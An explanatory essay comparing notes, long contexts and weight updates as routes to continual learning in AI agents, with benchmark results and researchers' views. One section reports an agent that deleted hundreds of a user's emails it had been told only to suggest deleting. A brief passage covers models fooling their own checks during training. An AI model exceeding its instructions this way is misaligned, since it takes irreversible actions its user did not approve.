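If input costs $5 per million tokens and rereading cached text costs a tenth of that, rereading a full million-token window at each of an agent's 200 steps costs 200 × $0.50 = $100. With a 35-million-token window, which would hold a year's work, the total would be $3,500, even if the price per token stayed the same at that length. Rereading a 6,000-token index at every step would cost 60 cents in total. The 35-million-token window would also need 3.5 terabytes of fast memory for a single user if the key-value states take up 100 kilobytes per token.

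Notes let an agent fit a much longer history into its context window. Suppose the agent condenses each day's 100,000 tokens into 1,000 tokens of notes and reserves half of a million-token window for them. The space would last 500 days, or much longer if the agent kept most of the notes in files and opened them only when needed. But choosing the right one per cent to keep is difficult.

### How reliably models use a long context

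In his interview with Amodei, Patel objected that people see models get worse when the context grows very long. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter texts than the model later handles in use. If that is the main cause, training on longer texts should largely fix the problem, though Patel pointed out that the same amount of compute would then cover fewer examples.

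Some of the failures don't look like forgetting. Epoch notes that in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before the context window is full. Users also find that a model can put too much weight on its earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so they start a new one because the model would do better without that history.

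*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) surveys the research on agent memory and reaches a similar view. It lists task complexity, along with length and position, among the factors that can make performance drop sharply within the supported window. Epoch also found that leading models were getting much better at using long contexts, so failures from 2025 may overstate the current problem. But Lee says developers still try to stay well below the maximum context length, partly because of cost and context rot.

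The complexity of the task probably matters most for insight. Finding one sentence in a million tokens is much easier than noticing that forty remarks from different months have a common explanation. A model could be nearly perfect at finding the sentence and still be poor at noticing the explanation.

### Deciding what to keep

Because of these limits, most defenders of the view favor a moderate context and good notes. The quality of the notes depends on how well the model that writes them can identify what it has learned that a fresh copy would lack, and predict how that copy will interpret them.

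Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that agents could get useful memory without a breakthrough. He compared a model without memory to an office worker with amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the common errors and odd cases that come up even in data entry. He listed three methods that developers could adapt: managing the context, retrieving stored records and fine-tuning. He concluded that agents weren't yet using these methods to direct their own learning, mainly because they weren't competent enough, so their developers decided what they should learn.

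Claude Code now chooses many of its own notes, which suggests that this obstacle has shrunk since Herd wrote. But his list includes fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so it supports the claim that models will gain long-term memory more strongly than the claim that their weights can stay fixed.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that the choice is hard because the agent has to make it before it knows which tasks will come next. To address this, the company uses a process it calls "dreaming", which organises the stored memory and corrects mistakes in it. Gwern's daydreaming differs in that it searches old ideas for new ones. Epoch has suggested something closer to Gwern's idea, in which a model spends its idle time looking for connections between new information and what it already has.

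Developers could also train models to write better notes. They could have a model finish a task and write notes on it, then give the notes to a fresh copy working on other tasks, some similar and some not. The reward would depend on how well the copy did, with a small deduction for the length of the notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. This training would change the weights, but it would happen before release and teach a general skill, so the lessons from any particular job would still be in files.

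*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* presents the most developed version of this view. It argues that an agent can keep learning through two loops, without continual changes to its underlying model. The inner loop adds, merges and revises stored lessons. The outer loop uses task results to adjust how the agent manages its memory. For example, if an agent finds that its notes on failed builds improve its work but its notes on formatting make no difference, it might start saving more about builds.

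The paper also sets out four stages at which a lesson can fail. In the debugging agent's case, the note about Friday's crash has to survive until Monday, the agent has to find it, the agent has to take it into account, and this has to improve the result. The paper calls a failure at the second stage "functional forgetting", which can happen even though external memory avoids catastrophic forgetting.

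The paper is limited evidence that notes are enough. Its curves showing how performance would grow with more memory are synthetic illustrations, not measurements. By its own account, current agents do not reliably combine retrieval, updating, long-range use and selective forgetting. It also describes updated weights as one place to store memory, attractive for stable skills that an agent uses often. That leaves open whether notes can hold such skills without much loss.

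### Science as a relay

Human science seems to show that knowledge can accumulate through writing. When a scientist dies, whatever was only in their head is lost. Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets before his death in 1601. Johannes Kepler used the measurements to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse, which he published in 1609. Isaac Newton, who was born after Kepler died, explained the ellipse with his theory of gravity. No one person remembered all of this work, but it led to a major insight. An agent's sessions are much shorter than a scientist's life, but at the start of each one it can read all its earlier notes in minutes.

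The objection to this comparison is that each person in the relay spent years turning text into skill. Kepler had thorough training in mathematics before he spent several years working on the Mars data. A physics student who has read a chapter on mechanics can't yet do mechanics, and needs hundreds of exercises before the methods become automatic. Lee likewise doubts that another journalist working from his notes could do his job as well as he does. Scientists do pass on knowledge in writing, but each new scientist's brain changes a great deal while learning it.

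A language model has already trained on the textbooks and papers of nearly every field, so for most existing knowledge it is more like a qualified scientist who inherits a colleague's notebooks than like a student. Later models also train on newer writing, so an idea that an agent publishes this year may be in the weights of next year's models.

Notes alone leave a gap for work that is too new to be in the training data and too unfamiliar to use well after one reading. If an agent invents a new branch of mathematics in March, each of its sessions in April has to start from the definitions, although it can reread the entire theory in a minute. Nobody knows how much fluency a model can get from rereading. Amodei's phrase "a little weaker" is an informed impression, but his company sells the models. The comparison with science therefore supports combining notes with regular retraining better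 than it supports using notes with weights that never change.

### An instruction and an optimization

Critics of notes often cite information that compaction has lost in practice. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of messages, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary dropped her instruction.

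The evidence for this explanation is mostly Yue's own account, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the events as reported. Yue wasn't certain of the whole story. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

If compaction was the cause, the harness could have helped by keeping Yue's one-sentence instruction in a file and reloading it after every compaction. After the incident, the agent saved the instruction as a hard rule in its memory, but a saved rule is still only text that the model reads. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats such files as context, not as enforced settings, and anyone who needs to block an action should use a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool. A hook that required approval for every deletion would have protected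 Yue's email even if the model had lost the whole conversation.

The other example comes from Patel, who found that after he ran the compaction command, Claude Code would often undo an optimization that he and the model had worked hard on. The improved code was still there, but the summary omitted the reason for it. A comment next to the code would probably have prevented this. A test that failed when the program got slower would have been safer, because it doesn't depend on the model reading a comment. Patel expects summaries to do worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

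In both cases, a person or the model could easily have put what was lost into words. Better notes can preserve instructions, the reasons for decisions, failed attempts and measured results. If the harness also keeps the full transcript, the model can recover a detail in a later session even if it seemed unimportant at the time. But something has to prompt the model to look, and when it finds an odd piece of code, it may not know there was ever a reason for it.

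Notes cannot preserve Lee's hunches or the feel of a saxophone, and they are a poor substitute for the familiarity gained by working through hundreds of cases.

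## The view that understanding accumulates only when weights change

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, thinks learning is mostly a matter of gaining this kind of familiarity. In a March 2026 essay, he complains that people treat continual learning as a problem of keeping track of information, and so propose longer contexts and better notes. He is more concerned with how a system builds new knowledge, and he thinks it can do that only by changing its weights.

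### Information and knowledge

Byrnes distinguishes information about what is going on from knowledge, which is a way of thinking about the world and finding one's way around it. The debugging agent's note about the crash is information, while an experienced engineer's intuitive sense of how the code works is closer to knowledge.

Byrnes's standard cases are systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The deep Q network, which DeepMind published in 2013, learned Atari video games this way, and AlphaZero (2017) learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Such systems can start out knowing nothing and become experts, because each stage of learning builds on the one before. They also work out things that nobody has shown them. Byrnes thinks the brain learns in broadly the same way, and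 humanity developed language, mathematics and science without a teacher.

Byrnes argues that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she might become after twenty years in a field. He also says that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5, but this example is less helpful. GPT-2, from 2019, could take in only 1,024 tokens and understood text poorly, so it shows that a model needs a lot of knowledge in its weights before notes are useful. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether a model that already knows most existing fields needs new weights to add another.

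### A frozen copy of a learner

Byrnes's main example is about imitation, because a language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict human text. The imitator in the example is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

1. A deep Q network starts with random weights and learns Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. It improves over a million updates to its weights.
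2. The transformer observes the whole process and trains to predict the network's next move.
3. An engineer freezes the transformer's weights and has it play by itself, choosing the likeliest move each time.
4. The transformer now has to go on improving as the deep Q network would have done.

Byrnes thinks a transformer could copy how the deep Q network plays at a particular stage, but he sees no hope of it succeeding at step 4. The network improves because a program changes its weights according to a fixed rule. The transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates from its context. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run all of those steps. But an engineer who does that is running the learning algorithm itself and no longer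 needs a transformer to imitate it.

Byrnes applies this to a person he calls Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics well covered in its training data. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate Joe's learning during that month, at least in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

An imitator with unlimited computation could pass the test by using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method assigns every possible computer program a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the data best. One of those programs is the deep Q network together with its update rule. Suppose it is 100,000 bits longer than another program, so the shorter program starts with 2^100,000 times as much weight. If the shorter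 program gives each observed move half the probability that the longer one does, this ratio halves with every move, and the weights are equal after 100,000 moves. From then on, the imitator predicts mostly by running the deep Q network and its updates.

No real computer can do this. Training a transformer searches only among the calculations that a transformer with fixed weights can perform, and Byrnes doesn't think another full learning algorithm is among them. He says it makes no difference if the transformer reasons through 10,000 tokens before it moves.

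He does accept that a model can imitate a few updates. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how a transformer could do so for a simple problem, finding the *w* that best predicts each *y* as *w* × *x*. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of ordinary training on *N* examples, with step size *η*, gives *w* = (*η*/*N*) × Σ *yᵢxᵢ*. The prediction for a new *x* is then (*η*/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢx*). With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, the prediction for *x* = 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. The sum weights each example's *y* by how well its *x* matches the new one. A single layer can calculate it with a simplified form of attention, the operation that transformers use to combine material from across the context. If every layer did one such step, a model with 100 layers could do about 100 steps for each token it produces, though this problem is far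 smaller than Breakout.

Byrnes makes a good case that a frozen transformer can't reproduce a long learning process, but it may not need to. A person picks up Breakout in minutes, while the original deep Q network needed millions of frames of play, so the number of updates a slow learner needs is a poor guide to how much a faster one has to change. A language model might play as well by reading the rules and reasoning about angles. To show that models can't learn whole fields of knowledge this way, Byrnes needs a separate claim about what they can do with unfamiliar ideas in their context.

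### Other kinds of training and inference

One objection is that companies now train their best models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, for example by rewarding a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes admitted that his essay had moved too loosely between several beliefs. He still thinks that language models get most of their ability from imitation, but his argument does not depend on this. His broader claim is that no training before release can teach a model to carry out large-scale learning afterwards with its weights fixed, because the millions of learning steps would still have to happen somewhere.

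That reply works if the model has to carry out the same steps. But reinforcement learning could instead teach a model to take better notes, run more informative experiments and check its conclusions, all of which would help it learn with fixed weights. How much a model could learn this way isn't obvious and can't be deduced from the Breakout example.

Another reader raised the conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. If it does, a model should be able to learn anything its context gives it evidence for, up to the limit of its capacity. Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference can only choose among the hypotheses it starts with, and he thinks the true one here is far outside that set.

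For example, suppose the only hypotheses are that a coin is fair and that it comes up heads 70 per cent of the time, with independent tosses in both cases. The coin then alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses. Each pair of tosses has a probability of 0.25 if the coin is fair and 0.21 if it is biased, so after 50 pairs the evidence favours the fair coin by about 6,000 to one. Anyone using this method becomes very confident that the coin is fair and still predicts every toss at even odds, because neither hypothesis allows a toss to depend on the one before it.

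Language models have a much longer list. They can write new definitions and run programs they have just written, so there are few theories they couldn't state. But a model that can state a theory may still not think of it or reason fluently with it. The conjecture about Bayesian inference doesn't settle whether new sciences are like the alternating coin.

### Learning histories in the context

In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind appeared to have built a counterexample with a method they called algorithm distillation. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks and recorded its progress from unskilled to skilled on each one. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of this history. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on a new task of the same kind, sometimes with less experience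 than the original algorithm had needed. The context had to cover several attempts so that the transformer could learn how the actions improved between attempts, as well as the actions themselves.

This looks much like Byrnes's Breakout example, but with the opposite result. In his essay, he mentioned the work but was reluctant to take it at face value. After reading three papers in the area, he was much harsher, saying that the central idea doesn't really work and that the papers give a misleading impression.

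The tasks support a milder version of his criticism. In one, the agent searches a dark nine-by-nine room for a hidden goal. Only the goal's location changes between tasks, so the agent just has to learn which of the 81 squares it is in, or about 6.3 bits. A transformer that had learned to search the room, notice the reward and return to the same place would also produce a rising curve. In Byrnes's terms, it would have gained information. The experiments show that training can put a useful learning procedure into fixed weights, at least for a narrow family of tasks, but not that such a procedure can keep going for millions of steps and produce new concepts.

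### A new science in the context window

Byrnes illustrates his claim about unfamiliar ideas with a thought experiment in which somebody writes a giant textbook for a whole new science, wildly different from anything in the training data, and puts it in a model's context window without changing the weights. He is sure that the model could not understand the field, criticise it and build on it. He thinks a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, learned from training data that used them properly many times. He expects the model to fail badly if many complex new concepts depend on one another and exist only in the context.

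A reader objected that an agent might fill a database with the usable knowledge of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet, and that it would be arbitrary not to call this continual learning. Byrnes doesn't mind what people call it. The objection is strong if the agent can write the textbooks and work from them, but he denies that it can. If he is right about the one textbook, another 999 would not help, and the agent would have trouble writing volume two after putting the ideas of volume one on disk.

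*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest large experiment. Specialists wrote 500 contexts containing material that models could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, a new programming language or altered scientific definitions. Models must apply this material in 1,899 tasks, for instance by deciding a case under the invented laws. The one model tested without the contexts solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks. With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reports that the top score by late May 2026 was 27.9 per cent, from GPT-5.4.

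These scores seem to support Byrnes, but the marking is strict. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and a model fails a task if it misses any of them. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of the requirements in their run but solved only 22.55 per cent of the tasks. If every task had 17 requirements and a model met or missed each one independently, it would have to meet 96 per cent of them to solve half the tasks.

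Many of the misses also have little to do with understanding a field. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a model has to spot anomalies in a stream of events and give any skipped event number the exact label the context specifies, "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that finds the gap but leaves out the label fails. Zhong and colleagues classed 55.4 per cent of all requirements as local rules like this, about formats, order, checks and completeness, and only 22.6 per cent as about content. The rest were unclear. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement in 281 tasks, and about three quarters of those misses were local rules. If it had met those last requirements, its score would have been about 37 per cent.

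They also tried having the model list the context's rules before answering, then check its draft against the list and fix any mistakes. This raised GPT-5.1's score to only 28.1 per cent, even though its lists covered 94.4 per cent of the local rules the markers were looking for. The model could find nearly all the rules when asked, but often didn't apply them. That resembles a beginner who can recite a rule but forgets it in practice, which is the lack of fluency Byrnes has in mind. But forgetting a label is a much smaller failing than being unable to think with a new concept.

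Results on particular kinds of material are more informative. All ten models solved over 29 per cent of the tasks about new laws and regulations, where the answer is often in an explicit provision. Most solved less than 15 per cent of the tasks about new mathematical formalisms, which are probably the closest in the benchmark to Byrnes's textbook. Dou and colleagues also conclude that models are worse at finding patterns in data than at applying stated rules, but results on the pattern-finding tasks vary a lot. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall score, but only 16.8 per cent of those based on observational data.

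The contexts average about 10,000 tokens, while a 500-page textbook might have 250,000, and scores fell as the input got longer. About half of the tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones, but no context has more than twelve tasks. A reader of chapter 20 of a science textbook may need ideas from most of the chapters before it. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge in their tasks as new and the reasoning as something the model already has, whereas Byrnes is talking about sciences that also need new ways of reasoning.

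A sister benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday material. In one task, the model must find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3 per cent of the benchmark's tasks with the material and 1.7 per cent without it, so models evidently do use what they read, though unreliably. Bank statements are information, so the result bears more on the office assistant than on Byrnes's new science.

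If weights hold knowledge better than context does, a model should generalise better from fine-tuning than from reading. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this by giving models the same invented facts either in context or through fine-tuning, then asking questions that required a small inference. For example, a model that has learned that one imaginary animal is more dangerous than another should know that the second is less dangerous than the first. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from context, although fine-tuning did well in some cases. Fine-tuned models generalised better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in context.

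This counts against any simple view that models gain understanding from weight changes but not from reading. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, because the facts were simple and a model can easily hold them all in its context. He also expects a model to learn a concept only after training on data that uses it properly many times, and the added inferences are a small step in that direction.

A closer test of Byrnes's claim would use a model trained only on text from before some date, such as 1900. Researchers could give it a later textbook, such as one on quantum mechanics, and a lot of time, then set it problems that physicists solved after the book appeared. Until somebody runs a similar test, his claim about the textbook is a reasonable guess.

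### A century in a sealed data centre

In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines human geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in. He expects that they would develop entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with fixed weights and very long contexts couldn't do the same, because they would have to write and use a whole series of new textbooks, when they couldn't use even one unfamiliar textbook that was already written. He allows that future language models might match what the human geniuses could do in about a minute. The argument is his answer to Amodei's hopes for a "country of geniuses".

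Over a century, the humans could train successors, an advantage human science has always had. Byrnes specifies that the models' weights stay fixed, which denies them any equivalent, so his conclusion doesn't apply to a data centre that trains its own new models. He also doubts that language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights without outside help, but he says this is a different question from the one in his essay.

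He says he is not arguing that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether there is a method that would let them learn continually. If there is, he thinks the learning will come from a program that repeatedly gathers data and updates the weights, rather than from a model that has learned to imitate learners.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how much models improved over twelve hours of work on 134 tasks. Each model's average score closely followed the curve *S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*), where *S*max is a ceiling, *t*mid is the time the model takes to reach half that ceiling, and *β* sets how steep the curve is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 55 per cent, the halfway time was 0.8 hours and *β* was 0.93. The formula gives a score of about 51 per cent after twelve hours, and another twelve would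 add less than two points.

If a system can't build on what it has learned, Byrnes would expect its curve to level off. But the curve would also level off if the remaining tasks were too hard for the model, or if the easy improvements came first, as they usually do for people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same tasks to a version of the model whose weights changed as it worked.

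### Learning from one's own experience

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise, that all learning is continual. He finds the phrase "continual learning" odd and thinks people only began to need it when the field built systems that stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he says that nobody could get a PhD's level of experience from a system whose "weights never change". Creating a language model took an enormous amount of forming and organising concepts, all by changing weights, and he sees no reason why this should happen only once.

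He and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds, so whatever a system knows is a rough approximation. A system does best if it keeps adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Training on more human text, or on data from a simulator, can't replace this, because people decide what goes into the text and the simulator and will always leave most of the world out.

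The hypothesis gives a good reason for a model to keep learning after release, but a weaker reason for that learning to happen in the weights. An agent that reads notes about the codebase it is working on is also adjusting to its part of the world. Javed answers that context changes a model's state but not the model itself, which still responds to the new text in ways it learned during training. He accepts that context can hold some of what a system learns, but thinks the weights must also be able to change.

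His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, and they take two or three years to relearn how by watching their feet. A note telling them to watch their feet would not be enough to let them walk. But walking is a physical skill, like playing the saxophone, and it isn't clear that a theory in biology has to become automatic in the same way before anyone can build on it.

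Javed's remarks about scientific revolutions are more relevant to insight. He thinks that someone like Einstein gathers existing knowledge, forms new abstractions from experience, and uses them to plan and discover more. He says current systems completely lack this ability to form their own abstractions and reason with them. He offers no experiment to support this. The two men also have a commercial interest in the claim, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. They say they have an algorithm to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

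Sutton makes an exception for games and mathematics. AlphaGo could plan because its designers knew the rules of Go, and a program that searches for proofs can use Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, to compute the result of each step. Neither has to learn the effects of its actions from experience. If he is right, models with fixed weights should get further in mathematics than in a science such as biology, where nobody can supply the rules in advance.

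## The view that lasting memory is not the main limit

Sutton makes an exception for mathematics because a program can check each step of a proof. Some researchers think checking matters just as much in other fields. They agree that a model keeps only what its harness saves from a session, but they think it fails at long or original work mainly for other reasons, such as misjudging its own results or learning too little from each attempt. The forgetting also doesn't have to be permanent, because a company can train its next model on what the last one did.

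### Learning without imitating people

Nathan Lambert answered Patel in August 2025 with the essay *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He accepts that models don't learn on the job as people do, but argues that this doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He compares AI companies to engineers trying to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737, who have no reason to make it more like a bird. He expects language model systems to learn continually, but not in the way humans do.

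Lambert also questions Patel's standard of whether a model can replace an employee. He thinks it may be better to build AI that helps workers, and he doesn't think progress depends on replacing them. Patel could therefore be right about his video editor even if models kept improving at research.

If large insights grow out of small ones, a model needs some mechanism for carrying the small ones forward, whether or not that mechanism resembles human memory. Lambert proposes giving more context to more capable models, so on this point his case is no stronger than the general case for notes and long contexts.

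His position had changed little by January 2026. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he said that models can't take feedback the way an employee does, which he called a real limitation for replacing remote workers. But he still favoured giving models better context over updating their weights, and noted that many people never give a model the documents that would help it. He expected context windows to reach two or five million tokens during the year. He said a window of 100 million would take a breakthrough, and he thought a breakthrough in continual learning was possible too.

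### Checking one's own work

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in more detail to Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He guesses that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either on their own or because a colleague tells them, and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work in much the same way, so he sees no fundamental difference between the two.

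He thinks models are worse than people at two parts of this process. One is self-verification, which means judging correctly whether their own work is good. The other is sample efficiency, or how much they learn from each attempt.

Suppose that one in ten of a model's drafts is good, and that its own check passes 90 per cent of the good drafts and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the check passes 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so half of the drafts the model learns from are bad. Training can make this worse, because it rewards any draft that passes, including bad ones that fool the check. Greenblatt therefore says that the check has to stay accurate even when the model is optimising to pass it. A test of whether a build runs or crashes is much harder to fool than a model's judgement of an essay.

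Greenblatt thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to do. He thought lasting memory was not the main obstacle for most other useful tasks. In mid-2025, models working alone on software could not match three hours of a person's work, usually because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. A three-hour job fits in one session, so forgetting between sessions can't explain those failures.

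These gaps can be large even if they are matters of degree. A model that needs a million examples where a person needs one differs only in degree, but it can't learn from an event that happens once.

### What Greenblatt found in 2026

The three-hour figure was soon out of date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt describes giving models two programming projects that he thinks would take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance at the start and occasional nudges, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They wrote tests, ran the program against them, fixed what failed and repeated this many times. Bad decisions did little lasting harm because later rounds could correct them.

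Greenblatt estimates that models available in March 2026 could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, but only if the tasks take few resources to check and don't need new ideas. When he asked for improvements to an AI system that experts had already optimised well, the models made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

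He now names poor taste and judgement as the biggest obstacle to automating his own small research projects, and he doesn't list the lack of lasting memory among the obstacles. He has also raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30.

These results fit what he said about self-verification in 2025, since models did far better where they could check their work, and their weights stayed fixed. But he has not disclosed what the two programming projects were, so others can't check his estimates of how much the models achieved.

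His explanation of taste also gives his opponents a possible reply. He thinks that taste comes mostly from a model's initial training on text, or from reinforcement learning in a particular field, and that it doesn't carry over well to other fields. Both kinds of training change the weights. Scientists also acquire taste by spending years in a field, so Byrnes could answer that poor taste is just a symptom of a lack of continual learning.

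One of Greenblatt's observations counts against that answer, at least for ordinary projects. He found that a person who knew little about a project's current state could often see that the model had made an obvious mistake. That person had better general judgement but no memory of the project, so the model probably did not need more memory of it.

### Buying practice with computation

Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations of computation. In 2025, he expected companies to soon use 10^27 operations for a single training run, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. He argues that if a model could learn as efficiently as the best humans while using about as much computation as a brain, companies would already have enough hardware to make it vastly superhuman. He concludes that a model able to learn on the job would have to learn less efficiently than that or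 use more computation on each example.

The same figures suggest that companies can partly make up for poor sample efficiency by using more computation. A method that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same thing could still fit about three lifetimes of learning into one run. But the estimate for the brain is very uncertain. If a human lifetime takes ten times as many operations as Greenblatt assumes, the run equals 330 lifetimes of computation, and the inefficient method would fit in only a third of a lifetime of learning.

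A later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast makes a similar case. According to the essay, models are a millionth as sample efficient as people during training, but the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If a training run costs $1 billion and the model serves 10 billion sessions, training adds ten cents to each. On this view, how well the model learns within a session matters more than how efficiently it learns in training.

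Computation can replace experience only where more examples are available. A company can run 20,000 attempts at a programming task in parallel and check them all automatically. But suppose a chemist learns to handle a new material from 20 experiments, each taking a week, and a model needs 1,000 times as many. At one a week, its 20,000 experiments would take about 385 years. More computation can't supply the missing experiments, though it would let the model analyse each result more thoroughly, or practise in a simulator if somebody already knew the chemistry well enough to build one.

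### From one model to the next

Models can also accumulate skill over successive releases. Suppose the debugging agent finds a good fix for a difficult fault. The company could get this into its next model in five steps:

1. The harness logs the session, including the error, the failed fixes, the successful one and any corrections from the user. Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a talk by a company that sells tools for this, treats capturing such experience as the first step, because at present it is mostly thrown away.
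2. The company filters the logs. It removes sessions it has no right to use and looks for signs of success, such as a test that passed or a change that the user kept.
3. It turns what remains into training material. The successful fix can become an example to imitate. The company can also make a practice task by restoring the faulty program and adding a test that passes only when the fault is gone, so that a model can try hundreds of times and earn a reward when it succeeds.
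4. It trains the new model, mixing in older material to limit catastrophic forgetting.
5. It tests the model and releases it. Every user then gets whatever general skill the training produced.

People still do much of the selecting and packaging. Transformer quotes Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, who says that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

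Companies differ in how much they retrain. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically restart the initial training from scratch when new data arrives. Continuing from the existing weights takes less compute but risks catastrophic forgetting. Smaller updates are also common. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who appeared with Lambert on the Lex Fridman Podcast, regards the updates from GPT-5 to 5.1 and 5.2 as a kind of continual learning, in which OpenAI responded to what users said the model couldn't do.

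OpenAI released those three models in August, November and December 2025, about three months and then one month apart. A lesson can take longer than that to reach users, because a company stops collecting data some time before a release. Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it until June. If releases come every three months and data collection ends four months before each one, a lesson takes between four and seven months to reach users, or five and a half on average.

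Privacy terms keep much of the most useful material out of training. OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it doesn't train on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees. In August 2025 Anthropic asked its consumer users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but it excluded its business plans. Long projects inside companies and laboratories are therefore among the work developers are least likely to learn from. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to customers who share their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

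Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts much shorter cycles. In his reply to Patel, he describes a company that fine-tunes its model again every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. He imagines a clumsy version in early 2027 and better methods by the middle of that year, though he also says that his expected date for AI to start rapidly improving itself had slipped by a year, to 2028.

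He argues that AI will become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up the remaining research. If continual learning is four years away at the ordinary pace and AI makes research five times faster, continual learning would arrive in under ten months. But this assumes that a model can become a superhuman programmer without already being able to learn on the job, which Patel would probably dispute.

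Lambert expects less acceleration. In his 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he says that models are becoming central to building their successors, but that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. Over ten generations, equal gains add up to ten times the first gain, while gains that each grow by a fifth add up to about 26 times the first. Insight can compound in either case, because later gains can depend on earlier ones without being larger.

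### One laboratory's half-formed project

Retraining works best for skills that many users share. Suppose a laboratory has run 30 experiments on a catalyst that behaves strangely on humid days, and nobody knows why or whether it matters. Even if the laboratory shares its logs, a filter that selects for success will probably drop them, because nothing has succeeded yet. Once the laboratory solves the problem and publishes a paper, the next model can train on it, but by then somebody has already had the insight. Retraining is good at passing on finished discoveries, but the argument from accumulation is about fragments whose value nobody can see yet.

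The laboratory could pay for its own version of the model. Patel estimates that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it produces more than about 2,400 sequences of text at once. A laboratory running 100 agents at once would use about 4 per cent of that capacity. If the hardware cost stayed the same, each agent would cost about 24 times as much to run. A small add-on to a shared model would avoid most of this cost. Raschka warns that such add-ons learn less than full retraining does, though they also forget less.

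More practically, the laboratory can keep its own records and give them to each new model, although this has the same limits as any other handover through notes.

### Whether a successor's gain counts

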